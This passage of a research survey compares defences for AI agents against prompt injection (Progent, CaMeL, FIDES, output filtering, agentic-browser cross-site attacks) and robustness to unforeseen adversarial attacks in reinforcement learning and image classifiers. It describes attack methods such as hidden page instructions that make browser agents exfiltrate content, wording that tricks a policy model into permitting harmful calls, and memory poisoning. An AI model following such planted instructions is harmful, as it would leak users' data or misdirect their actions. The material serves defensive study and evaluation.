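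In the paper's running example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes rules for reading emails and posting on Slack, and this expansion needs approval. When the agent learns that the account's name is "alice", the rules narrow automatically to messages for that account. One of the recent emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries, but no rule allows it to send email. If the attack also leads the policy model to propose such a rule, the solver detects the expansion and holds it for approval.

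Progent is easier to adopt than CaMeL and FIDES because developers can put it between an existing agent and its tools, while the other two require them to rebuild the agent.

### What the restrictions cost

The designers of all three systems tested them on AgentDojo. In each cell of the table, the figure for the undefended agent comes first.

| System | Model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
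|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | none with the defence | 84% → 77% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 → 0 cases | 84% → 50% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same, according to Shi and colleagues |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the models, policies and ways of counting attacks all differ. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process and developers pay for).

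In Costa and colleagues' headline comparison, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same restrictions. It completed far fewer than an agent under no restrictions, with the rate falling from 99% to 53% in banking and from 93% to 48% on Slack. Much of this loss was intentional, since many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is meant to prevent. The rest came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. A stronger model, o1, used the system better and raised the rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

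The figure of zero successful attacks also depends partly on how Costa and colleagues labelled data and counted successes. Someone has to decide which data is untrusted, and they applied that label to every field that the benchmark's attacks use. The owner of a real mailbox doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The benchmark's own scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES. Costa and colleagues rejected them after checking by hand, because their count excludes calls that the software had already blocked, actions that the policy permits, and attacks that only alter text.

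Progent achieved its 1.0% without protection from the rule against expanding permissions, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The result therefore depended on how well the policy model resisted the attacks. When a careful person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of changes to the rules needed review. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent with automatic approval reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

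### An adaptive test of Progent

All of these headline figures come from static attacks, which many other defences withstood before adaptive attackers broke them. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on Progent and found that they raised the attack success rate only slightly. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that builds its security tools on this type of defence, ran an independent test.

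Their attack targets the policy model, the only part of the defence that an attacker can still reach with planted text. The text describes the harmful action as harmless, necessary and already authorised, to get the policy model to add a rule allowing it. The agent and the policy model both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The test paired eight user tasks from each of three areas with every attacker goal for that area, and the team ran it three times. The table shows the share of these combinations in which the attack succeeded.

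| Area | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held against the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. On average it did worse than the standard attack, which an attacker who knew about Progent could have used instead. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's gentler wording, meant to seem harmless to the policy model, also made the agent less likely to follow the planted instructions. The office tasks did not test Progent, because the small model ignored the planted instructions there even without a defence.

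The result may not hold for larger models, because a more capable agent could carry out more complicated attacks, while a more capable policy model might be harder to fool. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one template and didn't optimise its wording by computer. They also didn't test an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow, which they consider the natural next step. Even so, the result is some evidence that a check in program code is harder to get around than a detector, because an attacker who has fooled every model involved still needs a rule that permits the harmful call.

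Progent's drawbacks were much larger than in Shi and colleagues' own tests. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of user tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, and using Progent required about 15 times as many calls to the language model. The small policy model may have written poor rules, whereas Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write theirs.

### Filtering what the model says

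A program can also check a model's reply before anyone sees it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They put three secrets, including a login token, into the developer's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model, playing a user, tried to extract them. It wrote ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and developed the most successful ones further.

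Five defences that relied on recognising attacks or on the model following its instructions all eventually failed. A filter on the user's messages lasted 39 rounds, and written rules against revealing secrets lasted 49. Repeating the rules at the start and end of the instructions worked best of the five, but failed in round 277. The output filter, a few lines of code that block any reply containing text from the developer's instructions, prevented every leak, both alone and combined with the other defences. The paper reports 15,000 attacks without a leak, although the six runs it describes would add up to 30,000.

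The task suited the filter unusually well. The filter had the exact strings to search for, and the scoring also looked for exact matches. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have let it pass and the scoring would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both can miss encoded or reworded secrets. The claim that only output filtering held also needs qualifying, because no exact copy of a secret leaked when all the other defences were combined without the filter. In that setup, 23 of 5,000 attacks got something out, but the highest score was 0.1, and a single secret would have scored 0.3.

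The model in this study had no tools, and the attacker was the user. An agent that pays the wrong account after reading a stranger's email produces no secret string for a filter to find. The study is good evidence for using a simple filter to stop leaks of known passwords, but little evidence about preventing harmful actions. Deep and colleagues also advise keeping secrets out of the model's instructions, which is safer.

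### What the restrictions leave open

An attacker can do harm through an action that the policy allows. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, an instruction in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES will deliver as planned. A false amount on a bill can change a payment that the user requested. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that make an agent prefer one legitimate hotel to another, and removed two such attacks from their test. They argue that someone who controls the hotel's description can simply lie in it, and that a person reading it would be fooled too. That is true, but the user still ends up in the wrong hotel. CaMeL's designers likewise don't try to prevent attacks that only affect text, such as a misleading summary.

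The policies can also be wrong. A rule might allow payments to anyone, including a thief, or be too narrow for the agent to do its job. Willison doubts that ordinary users can write such policies, and admits that he struggles with them after two decades of work on application security. If a language model writes them instead, an attacker can try to deceive that model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may relax the rules when a tool returns hostile text. Labels can be wrong too. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES treats data as trusted if its label is forgotten, and that all these systems trust whatever the user types, including text copied from a malicious page.

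The hardest cases are tasks whose plan has to depend on what the agent reads. *AgentDyn* (2026), which presents a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, counts only 6 among AgentDojo's 97 that require the agent to change its plan along the way, so a system with a fixed plan can look more useful on AgentDojo than it is. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of six such tasks. Ma and colleagues report that on AgentDyn's tasks, no attack on CaMeL succeeded with any model tested, but CaMeL also completed none of the users' tasks. They add that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools, so some of those failures may be due to missing policies rather than its design.

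FIDES's yes-or-no answers help when a few possible next steps are known in advance, but not with a to-do list that could contain anything. For such tasks, these systems mostly have to ask the user, which brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has worked out which of these tasks an agent can do securely.

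### Browser agents and the barrier between websites

Web browsers have had a strict restriction of this kind since 1995. The *same-origin policy* stops one website from reading or changing another, so a malicious page can't read a bank account open in another tab, or even a bank page embedded in a frame on the malicious page itself. An agent that works across the whole browser can still carry information from one site to another.

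Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. In four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity Comet), the agent could both read embedded frames from other sites and type into pages. In one possible attack, a malicious page embeds a frame from another site and contains a hidden instruction to include the frame in any summary and enter the summary into a form. When the user asks for a summary, the agent obeys, and the form sends the other site's content to the attacker. Many sensitive sites don't allow others to embed them, but the attack also works in reverse, with a malicious advertisement that steals content from the page around it.

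The researchers made both versions work on Atlas. For the other three browsers, they showed that the agent had the necessary access, but didn't find an instruction that it would follow. They didn't search very hard for one, since they were studying the browsers' design. In their basic test, they asked each agent to do what the page instructed. This is easier for an attacker than a real injection, where the user asks for something else. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't contain a complete prompt injection attack.

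Newer models are much better at ignoring planted instructions, and the browsers may have changed since the tests. But when an agent can read one site and write to another, keeping the two sites separate depends entirely on the model's resistance to such instructions. In the tests, Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots, and Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside web pages.

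Several agents also mixed information from different sites in their memory of past conversations. An attacker could therefore use a fake bank page to plant a false telephone number that the agent later gives to the user as the bank's. The attack requires no hidden instruction, so a model that ignores every injected instruction could still pass on the number.

Some developers already limit what their agents can access. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google says its agent can use only sites related to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the browser decides which sites are related. They suggest using a separate agent for each site and labelling information with its source, much as FIDES does. Firefox was the most restrictive browser in the study. Its agent received only the text of the main page, and only when the user clicked a button to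 summarise it. According to the University of Washington's summary of the study, this agent was the least risky of those tested and could also do the least.

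## Whether robustness to known attacks extends to unforeseen ones

A browser agent that can't open other sites can't leak their contents, whatever trick an attacker invents. Most defences are less general, because their designers trained or tested them on particular attacks. A new attack can differ from those in four ways:

- Stronger search: the attacker stays within the same budget but finds more damaging changes, as PA-AD does compared with random noise.
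- New variant: the attack takes a new form but works on the same principle, such as a larger ring in Go.
- Different point of entry: the attacker interferes with another part of the loop, such as the motor commands of a robot that trained on false sensor readings.
- New goal: the attacker wants something else, such as to avoid detection, or to bias a review instead of stealing a password.

An attack can be new in several of these ways at once. A threat model that sets a budget nominally covers every attack within it. If a stronger search finds an attack within the budget that breaks the defence, the training was too weak, but the threat model may still have been right. An attack with a new point of entry or a new goal can fall outside the threat model.

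### Results from the eight cases

The table shows one defence from each case and the main way in which the later attack was new.

| Case | Defence | Known attacks | New attacks | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot (Hopper) | Training on false readings | Return of 2,755 | Return of 291 | Stronger search |
| Run-time detection | Anomaly detector | Alarm in 96–100% of runs | Alarm in 0–4% of runs | New goal (avoiding detection) |
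| Power grid | Training on random line cuts | Blackout after 102 steps | Blackout after 24 steps | Stronger search |
| Assistive robot | Training on harmful movements | No separate figure | Area under the curve falls from 0.630 to 0.473 (lower is better) | New variant |
| People checking an assistant | Alert that interrupts their work | 40% notice (cover letter) | 15% notice (inflated price) | New variant |
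| Go | Nine rounds of training | Attackers win under 5% of games | Attacker wins 81% of games | New variant |
| Language model trained to resist | Meta SecAlign | 2% of attacks succeed | 96% succeed | Stronger search |
| Language model with limited permissions | Progent | 4.2% of attacks succeed | 2.6% succeed | New variant |

In six of the eight rows, the defence did much worse against the new attack. The two exceptions are Progent, which faced only a weak attack, and the assistive robot, whose test partners came from the same search as its training examples. The row on people is only loosely comparable to the others, because nobody had taught the participants to recognise any attack and the two figures come from different tasks.

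These rows aren't a random sample, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works. In a more encouraging example, GPT-5.6 resisted most of the attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training.

None of the rows covers an attack that enters at a different point from the one the defence protects, because researchers nearly always test a defence at that point. The closest evidence comes from robots that trained against pushes and then coped better with changes in mass and friction, which are physically similar to pushes. When the points of entry are very different, we can sometimes tell without a test that the defence won't help. For example, an operator's approval doesn't stop an attacker who changes the command afterwards.

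### Two attacks designed to get past existing defences

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against an attacker that had never had access to the target controller. The attacker had only 20 recordings of the controller working normally and a simulator of the same task. It used these to train its own controller, along with a model of how the machine moves and a score for how much a state differs from those in the safe recordings. It then ran PGD on its own models to find false readings that should lead to unsafe states, and fed those readings to the real controller.

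In 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, this attack caused more safety violations than any other attack with equally little access. In seven of those, it also did more harm than attacks that used the victim's own estimates of reward and danger. A defence that penalises changes of action, as SA-PPO does, reduced the violations, while the forms of adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. Altering the recordings to mislead the attacker was also unreliable. The penalty may have worked because it discourages any large reaction to a small false reading, however the attacker finds that reading.

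A penalty of this kind can't help if the false observation is far from the true one. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that defences for agents that see images look strong mainly because the usual attacks hardly change what a picture shows. In their driving example, PGD could change each pixel by up to 15 of 255 brightness levels, which made the image visibly noisy but left the pedestrians in the same place.

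The SHIFT attack uses an image generator trained on normal runs to produce a realistic picture that fits what the agent saw before. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing, and another shows the car an imaginary trip in which it has already passed the crossing. SHIFT cut agents' returns by more than half in various environments and defeated every defence tested, including ones that use a similar generator to clean up the image. It assumes a very powerful attacker, who knows the policy and the defences, sees the true state at every step, and can replace the whole image.

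### Training to reduce regret

Adversarial training prepares an agent for particular attackers. An alternative is to teach it to avoid situations where a false observation would be harmful, whichever attacker produces it. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) does this by minimising *regret*, defined as a policy's return without an attack minus its return under attack.

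To find the largest regret exactly, they would have to search through every possible attacker. They use an approximation instead. If the agent observes z and takes action a, its regret is

δ(z, a) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ · (regret from the next step on)

where N(z) is the set of true states that could be behind the observation. Suppose a car sees a gap of 20 metres that could really be 15. Overtaking earns 1 if the gap is 20 metres and −9 if it is 15, so it adds 10 to the regret. Staying in lane earns 0.8 or 0.6 and adds only 0.2. Because regret accumulates over the run, the agent also learns to avoid the states that lead to such dilemmas.

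Minimizing regret can't be the only goal, because a car that never leaves its parking space has zero regret. One version of the method therefore subtracts a weighted regret term from the ordinary return. The two basic versions, RAD-DRN and RAD-PPO, train without attacks. A third, RAD-CHT, trains against a series of generated attackers.

Regret-based training makes successful attacks less harmful, rather than making them rare as RADIAL does. The benefit is clearest on a simulated highway, where all the agents in one comparison scored about 22 without an attack. Attacks at carefully chosen moments changed RADIAL's action only 5% of the time, but its score fell to 4.2. The same attacks changed the action of RAD-CHT, which uses regret-based training, 60% of the time, but it still scored 20.1.

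Belaire and colleagues also trained an adversary against each highway agent, with a budget about 20% larger than in the agents' training. The adversary cut RADIAL's score from 28.6 to 2.4 and WocaR's from 21.5 to 6.2, but RAD-PPO's fell only from 21.0 to 20.6. RAD-PPO's advantage was smaller on walking robots. Under the MAD attack, it scored 2,783 on Hopper, compared with 2,401 for RADIAL, but on Walker2d it equalled WocaR. RAD-DRN did worse than WocaR on Pong, where most actions earn the same reward and the agent has few differences to learn from.

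### Adversarial counterfactual error

The regret formula assumes the worst possible true state at every step, which can make an agent too cautious. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) instead uses a weighted estimate of the true state. The *adversarial counterfactual error* is the return the policy would get if its observations were true, minus the return it can expect given its beliefs about the true state.

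The beliefs come from reasoning about the attacker's motive. An attacker gains nothing from a false observation that leaves the agent's action unchanged. So if the agent would act very differently in some nearby state, that state is a likelier explanation for what it sees. In the simpler version, A2B, each possible true state s gets a weight of

exp(KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities in s and in the observed state)

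and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. In the highway example, suppose the divergence is 0 for the 20-metre gap, which is what the car observes, and 1 for the 15-metre gap. The weights are 1 and 2.72, so the car gives a 27% probability to 20 metres and 73% to 15. The expected reward for overtaking is 0.27 × 1 − 0.73 × 9, or about −6.3, and the error for that step is 7.3 instead of the regret of 10.

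Training sums an approximation of this error over the run and weighs it against the ordinary return. A2B assumes only that the attacker wants to change the agent's behaviour. A3B usually does better. It runs a PGD attack from each possible true state and gives less weight to states where the attacker could have found a more harmful deception. A3B therefore relies on a model of one particular attack, although it never trains on attacked runs.

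On HalfCheetah, A3B scored 5,538 without an attack, 4,986 under MAD and 5,110 under PGD, while WocaR scored 5,220, 3,530 and 3,475 respectively. The theory supports the approximation much less strongly than these results do. It limits the gap between the approximation and the true error to γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest possible return and Ξ measures how much the attack changes what the agent is likely to see next. With γ at 0.99, K at 100 and Ξ at 0.01, the limit is 99, almost the whole range of returns.

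### A set of policies to choose from

All the defences for simulated agents so far use one fixed policy. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents PROTECTED, which prepares several policies and learns at run time which works best. A cautious policy helps under a strong attack but hurts performance when there is none, and the designer doesn't know in advance which situation the agent will face.

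The training algorithm starts with a set containing one policy. It then searches for a new policy and an attacker against which the new policy does much better than any policy already in the set. If the existing policies earn 5 and 8 against some attacker and a new one earns 12, the gain is 4. The algorithm adds the new policy and repeats the search until the gains become small. The attacker in this search is meant to reveal gaps in the set rather than to do as much harm as possible.

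At run time, the agent picks a policy at random for each complete run and gives more weight to those that have earned more. It divides each return by the probability of the choice, so a return of 3 from a policy with a 20% chance counts as 15. This makes up for the runs in which the agent didn't try that policy. With K policies and T runs, the expected shortfall per run compared with the best policy in the set is at most

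2H √(K log K / T)

where H is the number of steps and each step earns between 0 and 1. With five policies and 800 runs, that is about 20% of the highest possible return. In the experiments, 800 runs or fewer were enough to identify the best policy.

The next table gives returns under PA-AD, as reported by Belaire and colleagues in their second paper.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
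|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 4,148 | 3,895 | 2,387 | 2,779 |
| Regret (RAD) | 4,233 | 3,864 | 2,403 | 2,756 |
| Counterfactual error (A3B) | 4,478 | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 |
| PROTECTED, no adaptation | 2,331 | 4,480 | 2,210 | 3,103 |
| PROTECTED, with adaptation | 4,411 | 5,803 | 2,896 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED with adaptation does best on three of the four robots, and most of its advantage comes from adapting. But Liu and colleagues used PA-AD to build PROTECTED's set of policies, so the attack is new for RAD and A3B but not for PROTECTED. The last row also exactly matches the figures in Liu and colleagues' paper, so it probably comes from there. They ran 108 attackers for at least 5 million steps each and kept the strongest, while Belaire and colleagues trained theirs for 500 runs, so the rows are not fully comparable.

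Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't undergo attacks on hundreds of trips to learn which policy is safest. Adaptation suits tasks where a bad run does little harm. In tests on Ant, PROTECTED also did better than older defences when the attacker kept switching between attacking and doing nothing, a pattern that no fixed policy handles perfectly.

The two groups disagree about how badly adversarial training generalises. In their regret paper, Belaire and colleagues report that the return of an agent trained against PA-AD fell from 6,289 to 3,414 on HalfCheetah under random noise. Liu and colleagues report the same return without an attack but 6,215 under random noise, with the same stated ε. The drop may come from how Belaire and colleagues set up the noise, and it is poor evidence that adversarial training protects only against the attack it uses.

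Liu and colleagues also prove that some tasks need an enormous set of policies to match the best policy against every attacker. Their example has two states and two actions, and the agent earns 1 whenever its action fits the state. At each step, the attacker either shows the true state or swaps it with the other one, so there are 2^H possible patterns over H steps. For any set of fewer than 2^H policies, there is an attacker against whom the set falls short of the best policy by at least 1/4. With 20 steps, avoiding this loss takes more than a million policies. However, the proven loss is only a quarter of one step's reward, out of a possible total of 20, so the theorem doesn't show that a small set must do badly. In the robot experiments, three policies were enough to beat the older defences.

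### Tests with image classifiers

Research on unforeseen attacks began earlier for image classifiers than for AI agents. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced a test with six types of attack that developers should leave out of a classifier's training. Some add fog, snow or patterned noise, another warps the picture, and another changes the data in a compressed image file. In each attack, an algorithm adjusts the alteration, such as the fog or the warping, to cause an error.

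A network's score is its accuracy under an attack divided by the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, multiplied by 100. If a network gets 30% right and the best network trained on that attack gets 60%, the first network scores 50. The next table shows networks trained on the usual attack, which changes each pixel by at most a set number of brightness levels out of 255.

| Largest change in training | Accuracy without attack | Score on the same type of attack | Mean score on six new types |
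|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Light training on one attack tripled the network's score on attacks left out of training. Heavier training kept improving the score on the training attack up to a change of 16, but lowered the score on the other attacks. A designer who tested only the training attack would therefore have chosen a network that did worse on unforeseen ones. The best mean score on the unforeseen types, about 51, came from training on attacks that limit the total size of the change. Training on both types at once took twice the computing power and added only 0.2 points to the best single-attack result.

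Kang and colleagues conclude that current defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. This seems too pessimistic, since a rise from 14 to 51 is substantial, though the gap to specially trained networks is still large. Some of the improvement was possible without training on attacks. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of the training pictures, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy.

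### A theory of transfer

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask when robustness to one set of attacks should carry over to a larger one. The source, S, is the set of attacks used in training, and the target, T, is the set available to the real attacker. The attacker is unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more.

Their answer depends on the *variation* of the network's features, the numbers it computes from a picture before it decides on a label. For each picture, the variation is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted alterations, and V(h, T) is the average over all pictures for the feature function h and the attacks in T. They prove that

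(loss under T) − (loss under S) ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

where ρ and σ limit how sharply the loss and the final decision can react to their inputs. The designer can't calculate V(h, T) without knowing T, but can reduce V(h, S) and hope that V(h, T) falls too.

For a linear function, the variation under the known attacks, S, predicts the variation under the unforeseen attacks, T. If a feature is twice the input and S allows changes of up to 0.1 in either direction, the variation is 0.4. If T allows changes of up to 0.3, the variation is 1.2, and it would be three times as large for any other linear function too. But a curved function can be completely flat within 0.1 of the input and very steep just outside. Its variation is then zero for S and large for T, so the first doesn't predict the second. Dai and colleagues found that the variation of real networks grew fairly regularly as the allowed change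 increased, but they have no proof that it always does.

They then penalised variation during adversarial training. Without the penalty, a network trained on changes of up to 8 brightness levels kept 47.5% accuracy against the attacks it knew. Attacks that changed the colours fooled it on no additional pictures, but attacks that warped the picture cut its accuracy to 4.4%. The penalty raised the 4.4% to 18.6%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 82.8% to 72.9%. How well robustness transfers therefore depends a great deal on the new attack, and an average over several attacks can hide a nearly total failure against one of them.

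### Why the theory doesn't fit agents

Both studies assume that an attack leaves the right answer unchanged, as when artificial fog is added to a picture of a dog. For an agent, the right action depends on the true state, which the observation may not show at all. When SHIFT removes a pedestrian from the image a car receives, driving on is the correct response to that image, so even a car with a perfect vision system would make the mistake of driving on.

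The theory also averages the loss over a fixed set of images. But an attack on an agent changes what the agent sees next, and the damage compounds, as Schott and colleagues point out.

Finally, the theory describes an attack as a choice among altered versions of one input. That fits false sensor readings but not a motor command that the attacker swaps after the agent has chosen it. An opponent in Go doesn't alter the input either, and for text there is no good way to tell which alterations are small. Agents do have one advantage over classifiers: they can compare an observation with earlier ones and with the effects of their own actions.

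### Two worlds that look alike

Comparison can't help an agent if the attacker controls everything the agent observes. Suppose a car comes to a crossing. In one case the crossing is empty. In another, a pedestrian is on it and the attacker removes them from every image. The car receives the same observations in both cases, so it drives on with the same probability. This means it is as likely to hit the pedestrian as to get past the empty crossing. A bigger network or more training can't help the car tell the two cases apart.

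Some policies are still safe. A car that always stops, for example, will never hit anyone, but it is useless. The argument shows that an agent can't be both useful in the ordinary world and safe from such an attacker unless some action is good enough in both worlds. Many tasks allow such an action, like slowing down or asking a person, but not all do.

An agent that finds out afterwards how well it did could in principle learn that its observations are false, but Liu and colleagues prove that this can take far too long. In their example, the attacker always shows the agent the same meaningless state. The agent must choose correctly between two actions at every step, and finds out only at the end whether it made a mistake. With 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences of actions to try.

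### Limits that make guarantees possible

The argument fails if the attacker can't make the two worlds look the same. Liu and colleagues note that their example needs an attacker who can pass off one state as another in which actions have very different effects and rewards. The example may not apply if false readings have to stay close to the true ones and the task changes smoothly from state to state. Certificates such as policy smoothing and, more recently, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) rely on the same kind of limit.

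The value of such a guarantee depends on what keeps the attacker within the limit. In most robot experiments, the limit ε is only an assumption, since someone who can change a sensor reading by 5% can often change it by 50%. A designer can enforce other limits, for instance by adding a second sensor on a separate connection so that the attacker has to break into both.

Designers can also limit the agent's powers, which requires fewer assumptions about the attacker. Suppose a payment program lets an agent send at most €50 a day, and only to people the user has already paid. If the program is secure, a deceived agent can lose at most that much, even if nobody foresaw the attack. But the designer still has to foresee the harm, because the limit doesn't stop the agent from deleting files or giving false advice. This protection also fails if an attacker gets into the payment program or persuades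 the user to raise the limit.

Where no firm limit is possible, the remaining option is to repair the defence quickly. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies this problem for image classifiers. In its scenario, a company releases a model that resists the known attacks, someone publishes a new one, and the company has to update the model quickly without losing its resistance to the old ones. KataGo's developer did much the same by hand when he added positions from each new attack to the training. Every such repair came after someone had found the attack. In Go, researchers found the attacks and published them, but a thief who found one would have no reason to publish it.
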